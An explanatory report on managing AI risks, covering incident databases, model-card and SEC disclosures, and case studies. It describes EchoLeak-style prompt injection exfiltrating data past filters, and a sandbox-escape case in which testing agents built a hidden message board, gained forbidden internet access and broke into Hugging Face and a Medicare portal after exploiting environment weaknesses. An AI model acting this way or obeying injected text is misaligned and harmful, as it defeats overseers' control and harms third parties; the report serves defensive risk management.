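Suppose a company has 100 uses of AI, of which 12 are serious, about the same share as in the US inventory. Suppose also that a full review takes 60 hours, the low end of what Rismani and colleagues needed for their six analyses of one product. Reviewing every use in full would take 6,000 hours, more than three people work in a year. Spending one hour on triage for each use and then fully reviewing the 12 serious ones would take 820 hours.

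This saving is worthwhile only if triage finds the serious cases. If it misses one of the 12, that system will be among the 89 rated low. Full reviews of five of these, chosen at random, would take 300 hours and have only about a 6% chance of including it. A better check would be for a second person to spend 15 minutes on each of the 89 forms, which would take about 22 hours. That person should have no stake in the products and should look for a few specific facts, such as whether a system reads documents from strangers, can send messages or shortlists job applicants.

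## Comparing documented risks with recorded incidents

After triage, reviews and tests, an organisation has a list of risks, but it does not know how many of the problems that later occur will be on it. Researchers have studied this by comparing the risks described in model cards and companies' financial filings with the incidents recorded in AI incident databases. Their results depend heavily on how incidents get into those databases.

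### How the databases collect cases

The compilers of the AI Incident Database (AIID) began with Google searches, opening promising links from the first three pages of results and leaving out hypothetical and academic cases. Today anyone can submit a news article or other public source, and editors decide whether it describes a new incident. Under the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), an incident must be a specific event with actual harm or a near miss, and must involve an AI system without which the harm would probably not have happened in the same way. The editors record public allegations without ruling on whether they are true.

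The AIID groups all articles about one event into a single entry, however many people the event harmed. If the screening assistant wronged 200 applicants and one of them sued the employer, the AIID would gain one entry, even if fifty newspapers reported the lawsuit. It would probably gain no entry if nobody sued.

The staff of AIAAIC, the database behind the taxonomy of privacy risks, also review cases by hand. According to *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, they define an incident as a sudden disruption, loss, emergency or crisis that becomes public. A steady loss of 200 shortlist places a year fits this definition poorly until a lawsuit or a leaked document makes it public.

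The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that the monitor works automatically. A news service groups more than 150,000 articles a day into events, of which about 1,000 concern AI. Language models sort these and keep roughly 10 to 30 a day as incidents or hazards. The monitor adds new articles to an event for four days, so an article about a court ruling months later is likely to appear as a separate event.

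Duplicates and reports about no particular person can greatly inflate incident counts. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched the OECD monitor for US cases from 2025 in which chatbots had responded badly to people at risk of suicide or self-harm. They found 77 matching entries, but only three cases remained after they removed such reports.

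All three databases depend on what becomes public. Developers keep their internal incident records private, according to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025). *A Closer Look* adds that companies have little reason to report problems they find during testing, and that employees may conceal unapproved use of AI at work. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* notes that the databases rely mainly on English-language sources and undercount harms that build up slowly. The databases also define "harm" and "incident" differently, as *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) points out, so their totals are not comparable.

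### Why more incidents need not mean more danger

Mengesha and colleagues explain that a raw count of incidents depends on how readily people report them, how widely people use AI, and how often each use does harm. They tried to separate these factors for US chatbot conversations in which people sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They counted a response as harmful if the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them.

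| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AIID | 2 | 12 | 6 times as many |
| Conversations with a harmful response (estimate) | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
| All such conversations (estimate) | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% | Down by almost half |

Incidents recorded in the database grew sixfold, but by these estimates the number of harmful responses rose much less, and harm per conversation fell. The two estimates in millions are rough, because the researchers applied OpenAI's published figures to every company's chatbots. When they allowed for that uncertainty, their simulation gave a probability of only 59% that use was growing while harm per conversation fell. In another 32% of the runs, the direction was unclear.

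Public attention also affects the counts. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues that interest in AI brings in more reports, while journalists lose interest in incidents that have become routine, and that the loss of routine cases is probably the larger effect. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes, including privacy and cyberattacks, and finds that coverage of some is growing while coverage of others is fading or fluctuating. According to OECD's *AI incidents analysis and trends*, the total number of incidents in the monitor is rising but has stayed stable relative to all news events about AI. The rise could therefore come from wider use of AI, more news about AI, or both.

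Ten reported cases of biased hiring tools would justify adding bias to an employer's risk register, but they would not help anyone decide whether its likelihood is 1% or 50% a year.

### What developers write in model cards

Developers who publish a model on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, can attach a model card with a section on risks. Rao and colleagues collected all the cards on the site in July 2024, and few contained anything useful.

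| Model cards | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All cards | 461,181 | 100% |
| With a section on risks | 64,116 | 14% |
| With a section that names any risk | 9,668 | 2.1% |
| With different text, once duplicates are removed | 2,672 | 0.6% |

About 85% of the risk sections had no substance. In 52,983 of them, the developer had left the placeholder text from the site's template. Most of the other sections without substance referred readers to another model's card.

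Naming a risk was more common in October 2022, when at least 13% of 32,111 model cards did so. Rao and colleagues suspect that many newer models are adaptations of older ones and reuse their cards. An abandoned experiment also counts as much in these figures as a model that millions of people use. The models behind the 2,672 different texts had about 118,500 downloads on average, so a typical user may come across a real risk section more than 2.1% of the time.

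Rao and colleagues then sorted both the risks from the cards and 869 AIID incidents into the seven MIT domains.

| Domain | Share of developers' mentions | Share of incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 44% | 27% |
| System failures and limitations | 37% | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% |
| Overreliance and loss of agency | 0.6% | 2% |

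Researchers paid more attention than developers to the risks near the bottom of this table. In the version of the MIT repository that Rao and colleagues used, 12% of the risks concerned privacy and security and 17% concerned malicious use. Rao and colleagues conclude that developers are right to worry about bias and technical failures, which together account for about half of the incidents, but pay too little attention to fraud, manipulation, privacy and security.

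The 44% figure may overstate developers' attention to bias. Toxic content makes up 12 of those percentage points, which leaves 32 for discrimination and unequal performance. The researchers also counted every copy of a risk, so a sentence about bias that a thousand developers pasted into their cards would count a thousand times. Many entries are too vague to act on; for example, the only risk listed on one card was that the model "makes mistakes".

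Shares can also mislead because they have to add up to 100%. If malicious-use incidents doubled and nothing else changed, the share for bias would fall from 27% to 22%, even though there were just as many bias incidents. The study also compares totals, without checking whether a model's card listed the risk that later caused harm. The developer of a model that sorts product reviews, for example, has no reason to mention voice cloning, even if many scams use it.

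Privacy and attacks on AI systems each account for 6% of the risks researchers document. Among the recorded incidents, 7% were privacy cases and only 1% were attacks, or roughly 60 cases against 9. OWASP's incident records show a similar gap for prompt injection, perhaps because reports describe the leak but not the attack that caused it. The 1% figure is not a good reason for the employer to rate attacks as unlikely.

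### Incidents that involve generative AI

*A Closer Look* focuses on generative AI, the kind of model inside the screening assistant. Two researchers read 499 incidents from the AIID and AIAAIC and sorted them by cause, and an incident could have more than one. In 198 incidents, someone had deliberately used AI to harm others, often with a deepfake (a realistic fake image, video or voice). Problematic data collection and use played a part in 86, poor training data in 25, and prompts crafted to make a system misbehave in 19.

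Most of the incidents harmed people who had not used the system themselves. The rejected applicant is similar, because the employer chose the assistant. An earlier study of 639 incidents with all kinds of AI found instead that most incidents harmed the person using the system and that most were not malicious. *A Closer Look* attributes the difference to generative AI. That is plausible, since deepfakes are made to deceive third parties, but the earlier study used language models to classify its cases, and this difference in method may also have contributed. Journalists also like stories about deepfakes, as the paper acknowledges, and few people write about badly cleaned data sets.

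Reading incident reports can still reveal a risk that the taxonomies lack. The two researchers found one new type of harm, in which AI-generated material overwhelms a channel meant for human work. Several magazines had closed their submission pages after a flood of machine-written stories, and the researchers say the same can happen to job application portals. None of the employer's six risks covers this harm. If applicants' AI tools raised the number of applications from 10,000 to 50,000, the employer would have to rely even more on the assistant's scores, and the planned checks by recruiters would take far longer.

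### What companies tell investors

Companies that file reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must describe their material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important. They can be liable for misleading statements. The filings are written for investors rather than for the people a biased hiring tool harms, but they are dated, so researchers can check what a company had written before an incident.

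*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merged the three incident databases and removed duplicates, leaving 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. In 2,230 of these, a company that files with the SEC had supplied or used the AI system. Suitable filings from both before and after the incident were available for 1,901 of them. Language models labelled each incident, and each passage about AI in the filings, with one of the 24 MIT subdomains. Their labels agreed closely with a human coder's on samples of 100 incidents and 100 passages. An incident counted as disclosed if the company had mentioned the same subdomain in its filings.

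| When the company disclosed this type of risk | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Neither before nor after the incident | 950 | 50.0% |
| Both before and after | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |

Companies had missed 55% to 64% of the incidents in a group of risk types that includes discrimination and privacy. The share was 30% to 42% for a group that includes security vulnerabilities, and close to 100% for disinformation and damage to public debate. Allmendinger and colleagues attribute this pattern to differences in whether anyone can make the company pay. An attack costs the company directly, and victims of discrimination or a privacy violation can complain or sue, but no particular person can claim compensation for a decline in public debate.

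A company may know about a risk but leave it out of a filing because it considers the risk too small to matter to investors. In 2018 a machine in an Amazon warehouse punctured a can of bear repellent, and 24 workers went to hospital. Amazon's annual reports before and after the accident mentioned no harm from AI. The accident was serious for the workers but hardly affected Amazon's share price.

The 50% figure also depends on how narrow the risk categories are. If a company gets credit for mentioning any risk in the same domain as the incident, using MIT's seven broad domains, the share of missed incidents falls to 42%. By that standard, a warning about data leaks would also cover an attack on a chatbot. If any mention of harm from AI is enough, the share falls to 26%.

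### Why the filings improved

Companies missed 68% of incidents in 2022, but 26% in the first half of 2026. The drop was larger for discrimination and toxic content that harmed whole groups of people. Companies missed 85% of these incidents before 2024, but have missed only two of 62 since.

This does not prove that companies have become better at foreseeing their own problems. The share that disclosed any harm from AI rose from 13% at the end of 2022 to 57% in the third quarter of 2026, and most began disclosing at about the same time, after the release of ChatGPT. Of the 972 occasions on which a company first mentioned a type of risk, only 6% came within a year after an incident of that type at the same company. Companies seem to have responded more to general concern about AI than to their own experience.

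A company can also disclose many risks in a few words. Alphabet, Google's parent company, named harmful content, inaccuracies, discrimination, privacy and cybersecurity in a single sentence, and each counts as disclosed. Two language models checked 94 cases in which a company had disclosed the risk both before and after the incident. Each model classified the matching passage as describing the right kind of harm in 89 cases, but nearly half of these passages were general remarks, such as Microsoft's statement that "AI algorithms may be flawed".

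Allmendinger and colleagues cite research that found a similar, earlier change in cybersecurity. Companies that disclosed security risks used to be more likely to suffer breaches later, so the disclosures were informative. The connection weakened after SEC guidance in 2011 led companies to disclose such risks whatever their exposure. If every supplier of hiring software warns of bias in the same words, an employer cannot use the warnings to choose between suppliers.

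Even a specific warning does not show that a company has the risk under control. Tesla had disclosed the relevant type of risk before 93% of its incidents, largely because it had long warned of accidents with its driver-assistance features. Meta mentioned prompt injection in its January 2026 annual report, less than three months before hackers began using prompts to make its support chatbot give them access to other people's Instagram accounts.

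Companies rarely revise their filings in response to an incident. Only 23 of the 1,901 incidents (1%) led to a revision that named the technology, product, feature or harm involved. In another 33 cases, the company reported the incident itself. Where a company had already disclosed the type of risk, it usually left that disclosure unchanged or changed it in ways unrelated to the incident.

The results apply mainly to large technology companies. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft account for 76% of the matched incidents, while companies that had no SEC filings, such as OpenAI and TikTok, are absent. Scams are also under-represented. Malicious use makes up 43% of all 9,001 incidents but only 8% of the matched ones, partly because reports of a scam often name no company that supplied or used the AI. One warning for employers is that companies had disclosed the type of risk beforehand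 in only 24% of the incidents where they merely used the system, compared with 58% of those where they supplied it.

### Prevented incidents leave no record

Writing risks down may still help prevent incidents, even though almost half of the incidents were of a type the company had already disclosed. The studies start from incidents, so they leave out every risk that never caused one.

Suppose a group of companies faces 120 risks and has documented 100 of them. Ten of the documented risks each cause one incident, as do ten of the 20 undocumented ones. Documented risks then cause incidents a fifth as often as undocumented ones (10% against 50%), even though they account for half of the 20 incidents. If the companies had documented only 20 of the 120 risks and the incidents were still split evenly, documented risks would have caused incidents five times as often as undocumented ones.

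| | Documented risks that caused an incident | Undocumented risks that caused an incident | Share of incidents documented in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 risks documented | 10 of 100 (10%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 50% |
| 20 risks documented | 10 of 20 (50%) | 10 of 100 (10%) | 50% |

An incident database contains only the last column of this table. To compare the two rows, researchers would need to know how many risks existed in total, but nobody has a list of undocumented risks that never caused harm.

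Even with those numbers, the lower failure rate in the first row would not prove that documentation prevented failures. Engineers may document the hazards they understand best, which might have caused fewer failures anyway. If companies instead document mainly their most dangerous risks, the comparison could understate any benefit of documentation. Separating these effects would require comparing similar systems whose developers differed in how thoroughly they documented risks, for reasons unrelated to how dangerous those risks were.

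The databases' inclusion rules widen the gap. Under the AIID's guide, a near miss counts if something independent of the system prevented the harm, but usually not if a built-in safeguard did. Suppose a malicious CV tells the assistant to fetch other applicants' records, and the applicant database refuses because the assistant may open only the current applicant's file. The AIID usually wouldn't record that attempt. If the access control were missing and only a power cut stopped the leak, the same attack could count as a near miss.

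The employer can collect the missing evidence about its own system by logging every search that the database blocks. If ten malicious CVs arrive over several years and the control stops nine, the employer knows that one in ten got through, a figure no public database could provide. With only ten cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.3% to 45%. The log also omits attacks that nobody recognised, so the employer still needs its planned test attacks. For each incident, the employer can record whether the risk register already had a row for it and what that row said at the time.

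### Public documents and internal registers

Model cards and SEC filings are public documents written for users and investors. A company may omit a risk from them because it considers the risk immaterial, finds it embarrassing or does not want to help attackers, even though its internal risk register covers the risk in detail. Conversely, a company can disclose a risk without describing how it manages it. Alphabet's sentence counts as disclosure for several types of risk, but it does not identify any controls or who is responsible for them.

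Neither study measures how complete internal registers are or whether they prevent harm. Rao and colleagues list the lack of internal company records as a limitation. Allmendinger and colleagues treat a missed incident as a lack of disclosure, not as proof that the company broke the law.

A proper test would need access to risk registers as they stood before release and to complete incident logs from afterwards, including the attacks and errors that controls stopped. European authorities may come closest to having this access once the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, because they will be able to demand a provider's technical documentation and will receive reports of serious incidents. But Mengesha and colleagues point out that the reports will go to different parts of the EU system, and that no authority has to combine or publish them. The reports will also leave out incidents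 that controls prevented, so the authorities would have to ask companies for those separately.

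## Why documented risks still cause incidents

An organisation can document a risk correctly and still suffer the incident. To prevent it, someone has to test for the risk, respond to the result, keep the controls working and repeat the work when the system changes. This process can fail at six points.

| Point of failure | Example for the screening assistant |
|---|---|
| The entry is too vague to test | "The AI may be biased" does not tell a tester which applicants to compare |
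| The test does not match the use | The provider attacks the model alone, but the employer has connected it to a database and an email account |
| A failed test does not stop the release | The career-gap test fails a week before recruitment starts, and the employer goes ahead anyway |
| The control stops working | Recruiters approve emails without reading them |
| The system changes | An update brings back a bias that the provider had removed |
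| An incident teaches nothing | A recruiter deletes an email full of stolen records and tells nobody |

Companies rarely publish their risk registers, so outsiders usually have to work out from other records which risks a company knew about. A password policy, for example, proves that the company had thought about weak passwords. The cases below came to light only because something went wrong, so they can show how the process fails but not how often each failure leads to harm.

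### Controls that miss part of the system

McDonald's restaurants recruit through McHire, a website from the software company Paradox.ai where a chatbot called Olivia collects applicants' contact details and available shifts and gives them a personality test. The security researchers Carroll and Curry (2025) report in *Would you like an IDOR with that?* that about 90% of McDonald's franchisees use the site. In a few hours of review, they guessed the password of an old test account and found that an internal interface then let them view other applicants' records. They say the two faults made the personal data of more than 64 million applicants accessible.

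The researchers had first tried prompt injection on the chatbot without success, because it seemed limited to preset answers. An employer that tested only for AI-specific attacks would have found nothing wrong.

Paradox had rules against weak passwords but did not apply them to every account. According to its *Responsible Security Update* (2025), it had tightened the rules since creating the test account but had never changed that account's password. Nobody had logged in to the account since 2019, and the company admits that it should have closed it. Its penetration tests, in which testers try to break into a system, had also missed the interface flaw that made the account dangerous.

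The company disputes the scale, saying that most of the chat records contained no personal information and that the researchers viewed the details of only five candidates. Five of the seven records the researchers downloaded did contain such details, but seven are too few to show what most of the records contained. The number of people whose data the researchers viewed also doesn't measure how many people the flaw put at risk.

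Outside audits had not prevented the problem. In February 2019, Paradox announced that it had passed audits against two security standards, ISO 27001 and SOC 2 Type II (Krebs on Security, 2025). The company told Krebs on Security that its contractors did not have to meet its internal security standards at the time of the audits, and that this had since changed. But in June 2025, malware on a developer's device stole hundreds of passwords, including a seven-digit one used for several large customers' accounts, which showed that weak passwords were not confined to one forgotten account. Paradox said that few of the stolen passwords still worked.

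To find such an account, an employer can ask its supplier to list every account that can open its applicants' records, including test accounts, with the date of each account's last login. An account unused for six years would stand out in that list, whereas testing the chatbot would not reveal it.

The response was quick once the warning reached the right people. Carroll and Curry found no public contact for reporting security flaws, so they emailed people at random. Less than two hours after their report, the password no longer worked. McDonald's called the flaw "unacceptable", according to Fox News, and Paradox added a security contact and a programme that rewards people for reporting flaws.

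In January 2025 the security researchers Aim Labs told Microsoft about a flaw in its 365 Copilot, an assistant that can draw on a company's emails and documents. The flaw, which they named EchoLeak, let an outsider's email make Copilot send out confidential data without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft had controls against this risk, but the paper *EchoLeak* (2025) reports that the attack got past a filter for injected instructions, a mechanism that removes links, and a restriction on which web domains could receive data.

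The type of attack was familiar too. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI security, called it an extended variant of attacks seen in a dozen products. He warns against any system that combines private data, text from outsiders and a way to send data out. The screening assistant has all three: its applicant database, the CVs and its email account.

Adding more filters can create false confidence because an attacker can design one message to pass them all. Three filters that each stop 90% of attacks would let through one attack in 1,000 only if they worked independently. Fixing the wording and recipient of the assistant's emails protects it better because an attacker then can't use them to send data out.

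Microsoft finished the fix in May 2025, about four months after the report, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The researchers published their findings in June. An employer should decide in advance which functions it would switch off while it waits for a fix. It could do without the assistant's emails to applicants for four months, because recruiters can write them.

### Warnings that did not stop the tests

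In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could find and exploit security weaknesses. The agents escaped from the test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, the website for sharing AI models. OpenAI's technical report and its summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), describe how the company had seen signs of trouble for weeks.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI found, or what happened | What OpenAI did |
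|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July incident did not know how significant this was |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool reported suspicious activity, which staff traced to a security test | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that someone had taken administrator control of a shared software service | The security team took the service offline, blocked known routes and removed exposed credentials |
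| 7 July | – | Security tests resumed |
| 8 July | Agents regained internet access and rebuilt the message board | OpenAI did not stop them |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems | OpenAI did not yet know |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led investigators to the Hugging Face breach | OpenAI stopped the tests and informed Hugging Face |

Monitoring produced a warning two weeks before the break-in. The first failure was the decision to let the test continue, even though staff had connected the alert to it. The second came after the July repairs. OpenAI had closed the routes it knew about, but agents found another within about a day of the restart.

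These decisions look worse in hindsight. OpenAI has not said how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless, and a company that stopped every test at the first alert would finish few of them. But the agents in this test were looking for ways to break into computers, so the threshold for stopping over unexplained network activity should have been lower than in a test that did not involve hacking.

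OpenAI also ran the tests without some of the safeguards in its products, in order to measure the agents' full abilities. It later applied its product monitoring to records of the incident and found that the monitor would have flagged many of the dangerous actions, according to its technical report. In a test of ability, it is understandable to switch off safeguards that block an agent's answers, but this doesn't justify leaving out a monitor that only alerts staff, since that doesn't lower the score.

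The test contained a hazard that someone could have measured beforehand. OpenAI's models had never correctly answered 198 of the 898 tasks. Those tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Agents that could not solve a task kept looking for other ways to get the answer, including on other companies' systems. In training, some agents had also received rewards after exploiting weaknesses in their environment, which reinforced the behaviour.

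The agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's research systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data.

OpenAI then withdrew the test, stopped training the model behind most of the activity, and promised stronger isolation and monitoring. Outsiders need much more than a written account to check whether these measures address the cause. The Decoder reports that METR, the non-profit evaluator that investigated the agents' behaviour, wants investigators to be able to rerun the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour.

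### A breach that its victims learned of late

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It opened public and non-public files, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). OpenAI staff had already seen agents reach the internet without permission, so they knew of this type of risk. That does not prove anyone could have foreseen this breach.

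The clearest failure was in reporting the breach. The Australian magazine Information Age reported in November 2026 that the government heard about the breach only in September. The prime minister criticised OpenAI's response. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) describes emails and texts that point to delays within the government as well. An organisation that does not know about a breach cannot check what the intruder saw and may leave the same weakness open to others.

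The employer depends on its provider in the same way. Under the GDPR, a provider that handles applicants' data on the employer's behalf must report a breach to the employer without undue delay, but the law does not set a deadline in hours. The contract should set one for reporting both successful leaks and attempts that the controls stopped.

### A failed test that stopped a project

Amsterdam found bias in a welfare model, reduced it, tested again and then abandoned the project. Guo, Geiger and Braun (2025) describe the case in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*, part of a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw. The model, Smart Check, was meant to flag welfare applications that might contain errors or fraud so that they could be investigated. It used 15 characteristics of applicants and left out nationality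 and gender.

The first version still wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch applicants. The city gave some past cases more weight in the training data and others less, which largely removed the difference in its tests. In 2023 it tried the model on about 1,600 real applications, and this time the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. The city ended the project that November, after spending about half a million euros.

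Supporters of the city's approach can point out that officials looked for bias, measured it under real conditions and accepted an unwelcome result. An advisory council that includes benefit recipients had opposed the model from the start, and critics like these see the result as confirmation that the city should not have treated applicants as potential fraudsters. Ending the project did not make the existing process fair, since the caseworkers who choose whom to investigate can also be biased.

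The pilot is good evidence that a repair can work on old data and fail on new applicants. It is weaker evidence that nobody can build a fair model, because it tested one model in one city, and 1,600 applications leave few wrong flags to compare in each group. The decision to stop the project worked as risk management. The city ran a trial with limited consequences before full use, and an official who had the power to stop the project did so. OpenAI's staff also had a warning but allowed the test to continue.

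### Whether publishing risks changes conduct

The best evidence that disclosure can reduce harm comes from mining. A US law required mine owners that file reports with the SEC to include their safety records in those reports. Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017), cited by Allmendinger and colleagues, compared the affected mines with mines whose owners did not file such reports. They found that the rule reduced injuries by about 13% and citations for safety violations by about 11%. The comparison makes a general improvement in mine safety an unlikely explanation. The safety records were already public elsewhere, so the reductions seem to have come from putting them in front of investors.

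Public audits may have a similar effect on AI companies. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) retested face-analysis products from three companies that an earlier audit had named for poor results. The products' error rates in classifying the gender of darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31% and 23% for this group.

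That comparison is less convincing than the one in mining. The first audit did not include the Amazon and Kairos products, so they may also have improved, from a worse starting point. The three named companies also knew what kind of test to expect, and a better score on the same photographs does not guarantee equal improvement in everyday use.

Both cases involved specific numbers about named organisations. General warnings have a poorer record. The link between the cybersecurity disclosures and later breaches, for example, weakened once companies made the disclosures regardless of their exposure. This finding is about how informative the disclosures were and does not establish whether companies became more or less careful. But readers who cannot tell a dangerous company from a safe one have little reason to put pressure on either.

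Visible responses to AI incidents are rare, and only about 1% of those matched to companies' filings led to a specific revision. That figure understates how often companies act, because a company can repair a system without mentioning it to investors. Allmendinger and colleagues describe three clear changes:

- The driverless-car company Cruise recalled the software of all 950 of its vehicles after an accident in October 2023.
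- Meta switched off face recognition on Facebook in late 2021. Earlier that year, a court had approved its $650 million settlement of a privacy case in Illinois.
- Snap added safeguards to its chatbot, My AI.

Allmendinger and colleagues attribute these changes to pressure from regulators, courts or the press, not to the companies' own disclosures. An employer can create some of that pressure internally by reporting test results to a manager who can stop the assistant. Publishing shortlisting rates would add more pressure, but New York's experience suggests that employers with bad results will avoid publishing them unless someone enforces the duty to do so.

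### Practices for incidents involving agents

In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which describes ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents. It divides the practices into five stages, and the recent cases include examples of what can go wrong at each one.

| Stage | Practices | Example of a failure |
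|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Build technical controls; prepare the organisation and its staff | Paradox had no public contact for reports of security flaws |
| Detect | Monitor for unexpected activity; check and protect the monitors | OpenAI discovered the Hugging Face break-in about a week after it happened |
| Respond | Collect and analyse evidence; limit or shut down the activity | The June alert did not stop OpenAI's test |
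| Recover | Verify and strengthen containment before restarting agents | Agents were online again the day after OpenAI's tests resumed |
| Report | Coordinate with those affected; notify the government; inform the public | Australia learned of the June breach in September |

The agencies define a "control incident" as a case where an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise its operator's rules, controls or security measures. The actions do not have to affect anyone outside the company. By this definition, OpenAI could have treated the forbidden internet access in May as an incident, well before the agents reached Hugging Face.

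If hidden instructions in a CV made the assistant leak data, the leak would be an ordinary cybersecurity incident rather than a control incident, because the agencies count an attacker's prompt injection as an instruction. The distinction helps investigators find the cause, but when an alarm goes off, the employer won't know whether an attacker or the assistant itself is responsible. The employer therefore needs one response plan for both cases, starting with how to cut off the assistant's access to the database and email.

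The practices also cover near misses and include severity scores and drills. A drill would show whether the person on call knows how to switch off the assistant outside working hours. The agencies based much of this advice on established cybersecurity practice, but nobody has yet measured how well the full set works for agents. The failures at OpenAI show why a company might want such practices, but they don't prove that following them would have prevented the break-in.

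Responsibilities for AI incidents are also still unclear. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists clarifying the roles of developers, deployers and users as future work, along with updating the agency's guidelines for responding to cybersecurity incidents. Until those roles are clarified, the employer and its provider have to settle in their contract who investigates, who preserves the logs and who informs applicants.

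### Rewriting a weak register entry

The entry below for the risk of emailed records gives instructions that people can carry out and check. Many registers would have only a short description, such as "The AI may leak personal data". The entry is written as if the employer has already adopted its planned limits on the database and emails.

| Part | Weak entry | Strong entry |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | The AI may leak personal data | Text in an uploaded CV makes the assistant reveal another applicant's records in an email or in its notes |
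| Controls | Human oversight | The assistant can open only the current applicant's records; emails have fixed wording and go only to the address on the application form |
| Threshold | Medium risk | No disclosure in 300 attempts with at least 30 different kinds of malicious CV; a single disclosure is a failure |
| Owner | IT and HR | The head of recruitment owns the risk; a named security engineer runs the tests and can switch off the assistant |
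| Release gate | None | A senior manager outside recruitment approves each version only after the installed system passes |
| Monitor | Regular checks | An alarm reports every blocked request for another applicant's records; a planted CV tests the alarm each month |
| Trigger for review | Once a year | Any update, new connection, real alarm or similar incident elsewhere; otherwise every six months |

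Suppose the provider releases an update and the test produces one disclosure. Under the weak entry, the team could discuss whether the risk was still "medium" while recruiters used the new version. Under the strong entry, recruiters stay on the old version while the engineer investigates, and the manager cannot approve the update until a new test of 300 attempts produces no disclosures. If the old version has the same flaw, the engineer switches off the assistant.

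The controls have the best support because they do not rely on the model to resist attackers who adapt. Someone must still set up the permissions correctly, so the entry also requires a test of the installed system.

The threshold is a minimum for release. Passing it does not prove that the assistant is safe, because even if 300 independent attack attempts all fail, attacks could still succeed in rare cases.

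The evidence for having an owner, a release gate and triggers comes mainly from individual cases. Amsterdam stopped after a bad result, while OpenAI restarted its tests after repairs that proved insufficient. These cases make it plausible that having a named person who can stop a system matters, but the two organisations differed in too many ways for a fair comparison. There is even less evidence for the monthly alarm test, since OpenAI's alarm worked in June but the response failed. The employer should therefore measure how long the engineer takes to cut off the assistant's access after the planted CV sets off the alarm.

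There is no direct evidence that a precisely worded entry prevents more harm than a vague one. But a precise entry lets anyone check whether the work was done, such as whether the engineer ran the 300 attempts, which is impossible when the entry is just "human oversight". Precise entries take more work to write, so the employer should start with its most serious risks and give the risk of late invitation emails a single line.
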